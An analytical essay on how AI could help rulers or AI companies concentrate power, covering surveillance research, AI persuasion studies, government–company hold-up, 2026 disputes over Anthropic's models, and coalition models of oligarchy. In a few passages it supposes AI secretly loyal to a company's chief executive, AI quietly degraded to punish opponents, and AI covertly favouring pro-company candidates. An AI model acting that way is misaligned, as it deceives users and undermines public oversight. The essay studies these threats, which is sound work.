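The best evidence on whether AI helps rulers prevent unrest comes from China before chatbots. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter.

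Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, purchases of facial-recognition AI in the next quarter were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

Finding out whether the AI reduced unrest was harder. The police had bought it in response to unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot influence. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, some kinds of local weather make a protest more likely. The researchers asked whether this weather caused less unrest in places that already had more AI.

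In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect was at least halved. Cameras alone did not clearly reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result can be explained just by well-run or technologically advanced prefectures having fewer protests.

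A reduction of a quarter would be useful to any ruler but would not come close to ending protest. The estimate is also imprecise, and most of the unrest was local. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, two years after their data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules. The police used phone data and facial recognition to track down participants, but within weeks the government also made a concession by dropping most of the rules.

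Repression also helped the AI industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Many of the new products were for ordinary businesses. A techno-oligarchy might benefit from the same cycle, in which spending on surveillance funds better AI, which improves surveillance.

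### Newer surveillance and persuasion

The technology has since spread. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports much more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. These purchases tend to coincide with a wider decline in the buyer's political institutions. That doesn't prove the technology causes the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would want both surveillance and weaker institutions.

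Strong democracies have built similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, Russia's Sfera system and a Chinese policing platform called IJOP. They found many of the same features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These features included police access to data that governments had collected for other purposes, and staff who ignored rules requiring human checks. The comparison does not measure how much repression each system caused, but it suggests that a group that took control of a democracy would find much of the surveillance equipment already in place.

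Older surveillance states were limited mainly by the number of people available to read and listen. Language models could remove that limit. Suppose the government of a country of 100 million records 10,000 words a day from each person. Small language models in 2025 could read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for ten cents. At that price, reading everything would cost about $50 million a year, not counting collection and storage.

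Acting on the results would be harder. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning a revolt in a country of 100 million, and the AI judges 99% of people correctly. It would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 plotters, along with about a million innocent people. Better AI could examine each of the million more closely. If the rulers instead punished everyone on the list, they would give loyal people a reason to turn against them, since loyalty would no longer keep anyone safe.

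Rulers could also use AI to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to each person helped much less. The most persuasive models gave people a lot of information, and more of it was false than with less persuasive models. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

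Shifts of this size would not make a hated government popular, but they could still matter in Kuran's account, where making one person in ten slightly more cautious was enough to prevent the protest. A ruling group could also ban chatbots that disagreed with it and repeat its message for years through all the others in the country. But the people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot and had little reason to distrust it. People who knew that their rulers controlled the chatbot might stop listening.

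### Civil resistance and its declining success

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They reported in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people because joining them is less dangerous. Soldiers and officials are more likely to have friends and relatives in a larger crowd, and may then refuse to act against it.

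Violent and nonviolent revolts have both become less successful. According to Peace Magazine, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, however, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The figures probably differ because they cover different movements and use different definitions of success.

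AI cannot be the main cause of the decline, which began before governments had much of it. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but 1.3% since 2010. Movements also rely more on street demonstrations than they used to, and less on strikes and other non-cooperation, which put more pressure on a government.

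Labour-replacing AI would make strikes nearly useless, and machine police would have no relatives among the protesters. Bahrain's 2011 uprising gives some idea of what might follow. Chenoweth had observed that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5% of the population actively took part, but this one passed that level and still failed. Many members of Bahrain's security forces were foreigners, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more forces. These foreigners had few ties to the protesters and did not change sides.

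The success rate also covers only campaigns that grew large enough for researchers to count. If AI stopped most movements while they were small, successful revolutions could become very rare without changing the rate. That had not happened by 2020. Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns were more common in the 2010s than ever before, despite the spread of digital surveillance.

### Payments, shares and votes

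If AI makes most people's work worthless, the simplest concession is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Sam Altman proposed a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The government would tax land and large companies, collecting part of the tax in company shares, and distribute the proceeds to every adult American.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this plan. Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner because selling it benefits the butcher, not because the butcher is kind. In the essay's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. They could trade among themselves and ignore everyone else, so a basic income would depend on their kindness. Even shares would be "just pieces of paper" if a few people controlled the machines.

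One commenter replied that governments collect taxes by threatening force, not by appealing to companies' kindness, and that citizens of a democracy keep real power through their votes. The owners also depend on the police, because their property rights mean little without enforcement. Machines that reliably obey whoever is formally in charge could help an elected government as much as they help the owners.

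The commenter is right about a working democracy. But under a techno-oligarchy, voters can no longer remove the people who control the machines, so they have reason to doubt the promise of a basic income, as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model had reason to doubt such promises. How long a concession lasts then depends on what the rulers would have to do to take it back.

| What people have | How rulers could take it away | What might stop them |
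|---|---|---|
| A basic income | Change the budget | Fear of unrest |
| Shares in AI companies | Seize them, or issue new shares to themselves | Courts, and rich shareholders worried about their own property |
| Votes | Cancel elections or ignore the results | Officials and armed forces who obey the winner |
| Keys that the machines need in order to work | Retrain or replace the machines | The keyholders, who could shut the machines down first |

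Even democracies sometimes cut payments to their residents. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the veto was legal. A payment might still last if it cost the owners almost nothing. In an American economy ten times as large as today's, 1% of output would provide roughly $9,000 a year for each person, and many owners might prefer paying that to living among desperate people.

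Shares have the advantage that small and large owners rely on the same laws, so a ruler who seized ordinary people's shares would alarm the rich as well. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed the money, and by the end of the decade a few businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies.

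Votes are harder to take away, though rulers have often managed it. In Argentina, nearly all men could vote from 1912, but coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Those coups needed soldiers to cooperate, while a group with machine forces would need far fewer people to agree. The LessWrong essay therefore suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key that the machines need to obey an order. A large number of citizens acting together could then stop the machines, but no single person could. Nobody has worked out how to make this practical, and rulers might force people to hand over their parts of the key.

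Elites can also let citizens keep the vote but reduce its effect. In a later model that Acemoglu also presents, the rich can spend money on lobbying, bribery or private force. When democracy gives citizens more power, the rich spend just enough extra to cancel the gain, so policy favours them as often as before. A small elite does this especially well, because each member has more to gain. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, but white landowners kept a supply of cheap labour, partly through violence. By the early twentieth century, the Southern states had taken the vote away from most Black citizens.

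The result depends on the assumption that money buys as much influence in a democracy as it does elsewhere. If elections limit what money can buy, the vote does shift power towards citizens. Owners of advanced AI would be few and extremely rich, so an important early test is whether they can buy the policies they want while elections still work.

### The American elections of November 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large American test of this kind. The industry had prepared for them by funding a new campaign group, Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

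Every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of those in the Senate were at stake in the election, and AI became a prominent issue for the first time. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

Acemoglu's later model predicts that the industry's money would cancel out the voters' influence. Counting how many industry-backed candidates won is a poor test of that, because campaign groups often back people who are likely to win anyway. Most people probably also voted mainly on other issues, so a politician who sided with the industry might not lose many votes for it. A better test is whether Congress passes rules that the industry spent money to prevent.

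Such rules would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Congress can investigate without the president's agreement by having its committees hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. AI executives may therefore have to answer in public to legislators they did not choose and cannot dismiss.

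## Governments and the AI companies they depend on

Congress can make AI executives testify, and governments have much stronger powers over companies on their territory. But a government that replaces its officials with AI depends on the AI's supplier. One group might then command the police while another runs the models, and each could threaten the other's hold on power.

### What each side holds

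AI companies have the best models, a lot of computing capacity and the staff who know how to build the next model. If wages shrink, these companies may also become the state's main taxpayers. Governments make the laws and command the police and the army. They decide who may build a data centre, connect it to the grid or sell its services abroad, and they can take over a company. IANS's *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026) reports Emanuele Rossi's view that states still have the law and the army but rely on technology that mostly belongs to someone else.

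Governments are still much larger than companies. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours, while the biggest national economies earn many times that. The two also have different kinds of power. A government can close a data centre within hours, and the company that owns it has no power to arrest the official responsible. But the company can withhold its model, and the government can't get a better one simply by ordering it to be made.

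Nationalisation is the government's most drastic option, and the United States has used it. The federal government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. A ruling group that controlled the courts would not have to worry about such a ruling, but the company's staff might still leave. After Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott, and exports almost stopped.

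A government that seized an AI company could keep using its existing models even if the employees resigned, because a trained model is a file of numbers. But it would need those employees to build the next model, and without them it would fall behind its rivals. That need protects the companies now, but the protection weakens as AI takes over AI research, because a company whose models could improve without its employees would be much easier to seize.

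### Carvalho's "AI complex"

Carvalho describes how the American government and the AI industry could gradually become hard to separate. The process starts when officials exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection. Officials do this because they fear losing to China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care that they can neither afford nor safely cut. If they hesitate, the companies can threaten to build abroad.

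The state then provides money and security. The Pentagon doubled its spending on AI research and development between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. Officials also have reasons to favour a few large companies over many small ones. Competition reduces the profits that pay for research and may tempt companies to neglect safety, and one outstanding model is more useful in a contest with China than a dozen good ones. Because a thief can copy a model, intelligence agencies start to guard the leading companies as they would a weapons laboratory.

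These favours help the companies absorb other industries, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". Government backing lets them borrow cheaply, so they can outbid others for land, power stations, chipmakers and software firms. Amazon had already paid $650 million for a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania. Many suppliers would rather join the companies than compete with them, because the rules are lighter inside the complex. The old economy, with its labour and competition laws, still exists but shrinks.

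Customers outside the complex then face hold-up, in which a supplier extracts better terms once its customers can no longer switch. A firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its business around one AI system can't easily refuse a higher price. If the government has limited the number of AI companies and exempted them from competition law, they can raise prices together.

Finally, the AI companies' economic power becomes political power. Income tax revenue falls as people lose their jobs, just as more people need support. The government has to negotiate new taxes with the companies, which gain a say in how the money is spent. The companies can also punish an opponent by cutting off its access to AI, or by making its AI work slightly worse, which the opponent might never be able to prove. They could do the same to a whole country, which would have the effect of a national strike.

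Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but very bad outcome that could come about without anyone planning it. The early steps look realistic, since AI companies have so much money at stake that they badly need a friendly government. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, reports a projection that spending on AI infrastructure will reach $10.3 trillion by 2032, and an analysis that found the largest cloud companies have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than it has brought in.

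The later steps are less convincing, because the state can take away the exemptions, cheap loans and official protection a company relies on, which leaves the company in a poor position to defy it. Cutting off a foreign country's AI would also lose the company its customers there, and its own government could forbid the cutoff or order one itself. In practice, the company's home government may hold more of this power than the company does.

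### If AI becomes cheap

Most of this account depends on the leading AI companies staying well ahead. Carvalho wrote it in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek had reportedly trained an earlier model for only $5.58 million. If small organisations could run human-level AI on their own computers, no supplier could threaten to cut them off, and every country could have its own system.

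Carvalho gives several reasons why cheap AI might not spread power so widely. A model that is cheap to train may still need a great deal of computing capacity to do useful work. Governments might ban powerful public models because people could use them to make weapons at home, and a ban would protect the leading companies. Profits could also move to whoever sells services built on the models. In the 1990s investors expected the companies that built the internet's equipment to make the most money, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did better by building businesses on the internet.

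The gap between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and closed models has stayed small so far. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. If a company cut off a customer today, the customer would therefore lose a few months of progress and have the trouble of switching. This would change if the companies kept their strongest models to themselves, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

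### A benefits office with one supplier

Switching AI suppliers can be expensive even when good alternatives exist. An agency that pays out state benefits might employ 10,000 people at a cost of $1 billion a year. If a company offers AI that does the same work for $300 million a year, the agency could sign a five-year contract, dismiss its staff and save $700 million a year.

When the contract runs out, the company asks for $1.2 billion a year. The agency could go back to human staff, but their pay would again cost $1 billion a year, and recruiting them, training them and clearing the backlog would cost another $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year spread over five years. Leaving would therefore cost $1.3 billion a year, so the agency accepts the new price, although it is more than the agency paid before it automated.

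The company could instead leave the price at $300 million and change the conditions. It might ask the government to hand over the claimants' records to train its models, or to drop a competition case. On these numbers, the agency would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less than $1 billion a year.

The agency could have limited this pressure by keeping an alternative.

| What the agency kept | What leaving would involve | Highest yearly price worth accepting |
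|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hiring 10,000 people, with $1.5 billion in one-off costs | $1.3 billion |
| 2,000 staff, at $200 million a year | Rebuilding around them, with $500 million in one-off costs | $900 million |
| Its own computers, able to run an open-weight model | Running costs of $400 million a year and $250 million to switch | $450 million |
| A second supplier charging $300 million | $500 million to switch | $400 million |

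Having a second supplier does the most to hold down the price, as long as the two companies don't collude and neither is far ahead. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a company with a big lead would probably become one of very few suppliers to the government. The agency would then lose its alternative supplier when it most needed one.

Retaining staff hardly reduces what the agency pays, which would still be up to $1.1 billion a year including their wages. But the staff are very valuable if the company suddenly turns the system off, because 2,000 experienced people could keep paying the most urgent claims while the agency found a replacement. Owning the hardware also protects the agency against a shutdown, although it then needs engineers it can trust.

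Governments are already putting themselves in this agency's position. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that public services may become "private black boxes" as governments adopt AI whose workings they can't inspect. But a government, unlike a private customer, can pass a law that caps the price or forces the company to continue the service. The company's leverage in the example depends on whether the government dares to use that power, and whether the company could make the system fail in response.

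Hold-up can also work against the companies. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a mining or oil company could get generous terms from a government before it invested, then lose them once it had built a mine or wells that it could not take away. A data centre is almost as hard to move. After a company has spent $50 billion on one, the government can raise the company's taxes or electricity price, and the company will keep the data centre running as long as the income from it covers the running costs. But chips need replacing every few years, and if the government took too much, companies would soon stop buying new ones. Governments and companies can therefore hurt each other badly, but neither can do so for long without damaging something it needs.

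### Three tests in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that limits military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued, and two courts differed in their first rulings.

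The government did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, but it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Switching took longer, and Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began the next day. The targeting system Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026), so the armed forces were relying on a company that the government had just declared a security risk.

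The second dispute was about who could use the models. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, so the order affected Americans too.

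Anthropic obeyed the same day but objected to the procedure. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and complained that the order didn't specify the danger. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the model's vulnerabilities. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

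The June order is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading AI company from selling its best products, without sending police or waiting for a court. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once the government depended on those products. Customers had been using Fable 5 for less than a week, so few could have reorganised their work around it. An official would find it much harder to give the same order if it also shut down the tax office and the benefits agency.

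The third test concerns the rules for new models. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. But companies had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), therefore concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing.

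Three months later, the government seemed to reverse course. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies on voluntary safeguards and the companies' own testing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone.

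These two policies are more compatible than they look, because both leave decisions to the president and a few executives, with little involvement from Congress or the courts. A company has to stay on good terms with the president if it depends on his goodwill, rather than a legal right, to release its model. The president also needs the companies to succeed. Basu argues that Trump and the industry have tied their fortunes together so closely that neither could disown a failure. Voters and courts can still undo this arrangement, so the president and the executives are far from being a ruling group, but one might begin this way.

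### How likely is rule by company leaders?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published pseudonymously in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a rough estimate of 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and is aligned with its operators.

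More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. Their share is small mainly because the company's home government could notice the threat and block it.

These figures rest almost entirely on judgement. Some are direct guesses, and others come from a simple model that combines more detailed guesses. Such a model can keep the guesses consistent, but it can't make them accurate. If a company leader has to succeed at three separate steps to take control, a 40% chance at each step gives a total of about 6%, while a 60% chance at each gives about 22%. Few people could say with confidence which is closer to the truth, and nonplus accepts that the ranges are wide.

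The 23% is also not a forecast of techno-oligarchy, because it depends on two assumptions and counts rule by a lone dictator but not by a group of 100 owners. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would have to halve it, then add any risk from worlds in which they don't.

The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from each side's powers. But it depends on officials noticing the danger in time. Hadshar worries that AI could make events move too fast for people to follow, that powerful people could deliberately confuse the public, and that AI might replace the government employees who would have objected. If she is right, 8% is too low an estimate for the company routes.

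### Who would come out on top

Governments have the advantage while several companies compete. They can play one supplier off against another, as the Pentagon did in February, and no company has a police force. If a small group took control of a government under these conditions, it could probably subdue the AI companies within months. It would then need to keep their staff working, or have AI that didn't need them.

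Companies could dominate the state only if they neutralised its power to stop them. The East India Company failed to do this, even though its army at its height was larger than Britain's. Its directors, charter and creditors were in London, within Parliament's reach. When the Company needed a loan in 1773, Parliament imposed its first serious controls on it. Parliament tightened them in 1784 and transferred the Company's territories to the Crown in 1858. An AI company would be better able to resist the state if it were the only supplier of the AI that ran the army and the civil service, especially if that AI were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

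A company might also avoid a confrontation by influencing who runs for office. In another scenario that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue, but parties select their candidates with help from the big technology companies' AI systems, which favour people who approve of what the companies are doing. Voters, who no longer have jobs, pick whoever promises the best payments. The government keeps all its current powers, but nobody who wants to use them against the companies gets into office.

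A merger between the government and the AI companies seems the most likely outcome, with the state as the senior partner at first. Political leaders need the models, the companies need permits and protection, and an open fight could ruin both. The companies would gain power as the government dismissed its own staff, and the balance might shift a long way toward them without any formal change.

Such a merger would probably also last longer than either side could alone. Normally, the state is the main check on a powerful company, and rich companies can fund a government's opponents. After a merger, the public could no longer count on either to restrain the other. But the two would still have separate sources of power, since the government would command the security forces and the company would control the systems those forces run on.

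## Rivalry inside the ruling group

If the state and the AI industry merged, one person might own the data centres, another might run the company that trained the models and a third might command the security forces. None of them could rule alone, but each would control something the others might want, and no court would have the power to stop them from seizing it. Since insiders have toppled far more dictators than crowds have, these rulers may have more to fear from one another than from the public.

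### Who can afford to expel whom

Members of a ruling group can't make fully binding promises to one another, because nobody outside the group can enforce them. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models which groups can hold together anyway. In the model, any faction with more power than everyone else combined can expel the others and take their wealth, which the remaining members divide in proportion to their power. A faction of the remaining members can then expel the rest in the same way.

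Two people can't rule together for long, because the stronger expels the weaker, but three people can. Suppose their power is 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker members could together expel the strongest, but the weakest would then be alone with a stronger partner and lose everything, so the group stays as it is.

The most powerful member isn't always the safest. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives the example of a group in which one member has power 10 and the other three have 12 between them. The three expel the strongest member and remain as a stable trio. But if the group also has a fifth member with power 20, all five are safe. The other four have 22 between them and could expel the fifth, but the member with 10 refuses to help because that member would be expelled next. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the expulsion of a powerful member with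 the Soviet leadership's turn against Lavrentiy Beria, the powerful head of the security police, after Stalin died.

When members are roughly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on hold together under majority rule. A council of nine owners would therefore lose two members and then stay at seven, because any majority of those seven would have four, five or six members and would itself break up.

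Real rulers don't know one another's strength so exactly, and trying to expel someone can start a war. But if this account is even roughly right, a new technology can break up a ruling group that had been stable for years. Three owners with 40%, 35% and 25% of the power are safe from one another. If a breakthrough raises the first owner's share to 51%, the other two can't stop that owner even together, and the oligarchy becomes a dictatorship.

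### The price of loyalty

A ruler also has to pay allies enough to keep them from joining a rival. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, uses selectorate theory to explain how much that costs. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

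Suppose a ruler has $100 billion a year to spend and needs the support of 1,000 people from a selectorate of 10,000 officials, officers and executives. A rival could promise the whole budget to 1,000 supporters, or $100 million each. But after taking power, the rival would choose a new coalition from all 10,000, so one of the ruler's allies who changed sides would have only a 10% chance of a place in it. That makes the promise worth $10 million. If the ruler pays each ally that much, nobody gains by leaving, and the ruler keeps $90 billion.

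If the ruler needs only ten allies, the rival can promise them $10 billion each. But each ally's chance of keeping a place is now one in 1,000, so the promise is again worth $10 million. The ruler pays just $100 million in total.

In general, with a budget *R*, a selectorate of *S* people and a winning coalition of *W*, each ally receives *R*/*S* and the ruler keeps

*R*(1 − *W*/*S*)

| Allies needed | Selectorate | Paid to each ally | Kept by the ruler |
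|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $10 million | $90 billion |
| 10 | 10,000 | $10 million | $99.9 billion |
| 10 | 20 | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| None | Any | Nothing | $100 billion |

The third row is the closest to an oligarchy. If only 20 people own the chips, models and power stations that a government runs on, a ruler who needs ten of them can't easily replace any of the ten, who can demand half the budget. A ruler would get richer by using AI to do the work of officials, but would have to pay the AI's owners a lot to stay loyal if there were only a few of them.

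The size of the coalition also affects how the ruler treats everyone else. A health service that costs $5 billion might be worth $1 million to each person who can use it. A coalition of 1,000 would rather share the money, because each member would get $5 million. Members of a coalition of ten million would get only $500 each, so they would prefer the health service. Even a rich ruler therefore has little reason to provide public services if the coalition is small.

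Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, tested this prediction across Tanzanian districts. Districts where the president needed fewer supporters received more maize vouchers and road construction, while those where he needed more had better access to health care and electricity. This fits the theory, though it is debatable whether roads are a private reward, since anyone in the district can use them.

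When the ruler needs no allies, the formula gives the ruler the whole budget, but the theory no longer explains why the ruler survives, because it explains survival by allies deciding not to leave. A challenger wouldn't need allies either. Whoever took control of the machines would rule, whether that was another owner, an engineer or a thief with the right keys.

The theory also fits oligarchs less well than it fits paid officials. In the simple version, allies' only power is to give or withhold support, and a challenger can replace them with others from the selectorate. But an oligarch who owns a fifth of the country's computing capacity can use it to fight back.

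### Taking power from allies

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik analyses a ruler who uses the advantages of office to gain power at the expense of allies. The allies can threaten a coup, but the threat deters the ruler only if they can detect a grab for power and are still strong enough to punish it. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can make this threat, and established once they cannot.

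A ruler who controls 40% of a country's armed machines and needs half of them to rule alone might transfer one percentage point at a time, hoping the allies won't notice. If the allies have a 10% chance of noticing each transfer, the ruler has a 35% chance of completing all ten in secret. If a council inspects the records and has a 50% chance of noticing each transfer, the ruler's chance falls to about 0.1%. Even if the allies notice, each transfer may seem too small to justify a coup, and an ally who objects only to the ninth may find that the others think it is already too late.

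*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that dictators set up councils, parties and legislatures partly to solve this problem. A ruler who promises to share the state's income can keep it and claim there was a crisis. Regular meetings with agreed rules make that lie harder to tell. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party. The paper finds that leaders who share power through such institutions tend to last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns.

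But the institutions work only while the allies can still rebel. If governing takes half the power in the country and the ruler has 30%, the ruler needs allies with another 20%. If AI raises the ruler's share to 45%, allies with 5% are enough. Above 50%, the ruler needs no allies and can close the council.

Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) examines how a ruler can credibly promise to reward supporters. In a simplified example based on Gehlbach and colleagues' version of his model, a ruler with two allies faces two crises. Surviving both is worth 6 to the ruler and 4 to each ally who helps, but helping costs an ally 3 each time. The ruler must therefore pay each ally 2 after the first crisis to make helping in both worthwhile.

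If both allies help in the second crisis, the ruler is certain to survive. Paying both leaves the ruler with 6 − 4 = 2. The ruler could instead pay one ally and face the second crisis with only that ally's help.

- If one ally's help gives a 50% chance of survival, cheating the other leaves the ruler with 3 − 2 = 1 on average, so the ruler keeps both promises.
- If the chance is 70%, cheating leaves 4.2 − 2 = 2.2, so the ruler does better by cheating. A council where both allies can see who got paid prevents this, because both will refuse to help if either is cheated.
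- If the chance is 95%, each ally gains by helping in the second crisis even alone and unpaid, since 95% of 4 is more than 3. The threat to refuse is then empty, and the ruler has no reason to pay either of them.

A ruler whose AI did an ally's work would move down this list. Suppose each of a council's seven members appoints some of the officials and commanders, and one member runs the AI that gradually takes over those jobs. The other six keep their seats and money but lose the people who warned them of trouble and carried out their orders. Once the AI can run the security forces without the six, they keep their seats and money only as long as the member who runs it wants them to.

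The other members have a strong reason to act before that point. In the example, allies who expected the ruler to reach 95% would refuse to help in the first crisis, when the ruler still needed them. A ruler who tries to replace allies is therefore probably in most danger partway through, and safest if the change is sudden or secret. The others could also automate. If all seven replaced their human followers at the same rate, their shares of power would not change, and they would still need one another.

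### Keeping newcomers out

Oligarchs can threaten their own rule even when they cooperate. In *Oligarchic Versus Democratic Societies* (2008), Acemoglu compares a society where major producers make the rules with one where everyone votes. The producers keep taxes at zero, which encourages them to invest, but they make it very expensive for anyone else to start a firm. This reduces competition for workers and keeps wages low. Democratic voters tax the producers, which discourages investment, but they let newcomers in because new firms raise wages.

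The oligarchy does well at first because the people who already own firms are usually good at running them. Over time, some owners or their children lose that ability, or the economy starts to need different skills, but more talented outsiders can't replace them.

Suppose a well-run economy produces 100 and a badly run one 40, and an economy with both good and bad managers falls in between. All the oligarchs start as good managers. Each year 10% of the good ones become bad and 5% of the bad ones become good, so in the long run a third are good. The democracy always has good managers, but taxes reduce its output to 80.

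| Year | Output of the oligarchy | Output of the democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 78 | 80 |
| 20 | 62 | 80 |
| Long run | 60 | 80 |

If managerial turnover were lower or taxes higher, the oligarchy could stay ahead of the democracy forever. A new technology usually helps the democracy more, because the people best at using it can start firms there immediately. Acemoglu's main historical example is the Caribbean sugar colonies, which were among the richest places in the world in the eighteenth century. Planters held all the power there and had no interest in letting new groups into business. The north-eastern United States, where power was more widely spread, industrialised and overtook the colonies.

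Falling behind doesn't necessarily bring an oligarchy down. In his lecture *Success and Failure of Nations* (2012), Acemoglu also uses Venice as an example of rise and decline, but Venetian nobles ruled for nearly five centuries after they closed the Great Council. In one version of the 2008 model, the oligarchs' growing wealth makes them harder to remove, and they never fall if they survive until the gap between them and everyone else is large enough. Permanent rule would require the risk of being removed to shrink in this way, but the result depends on assuming that enough money can reduce that risk to zero.

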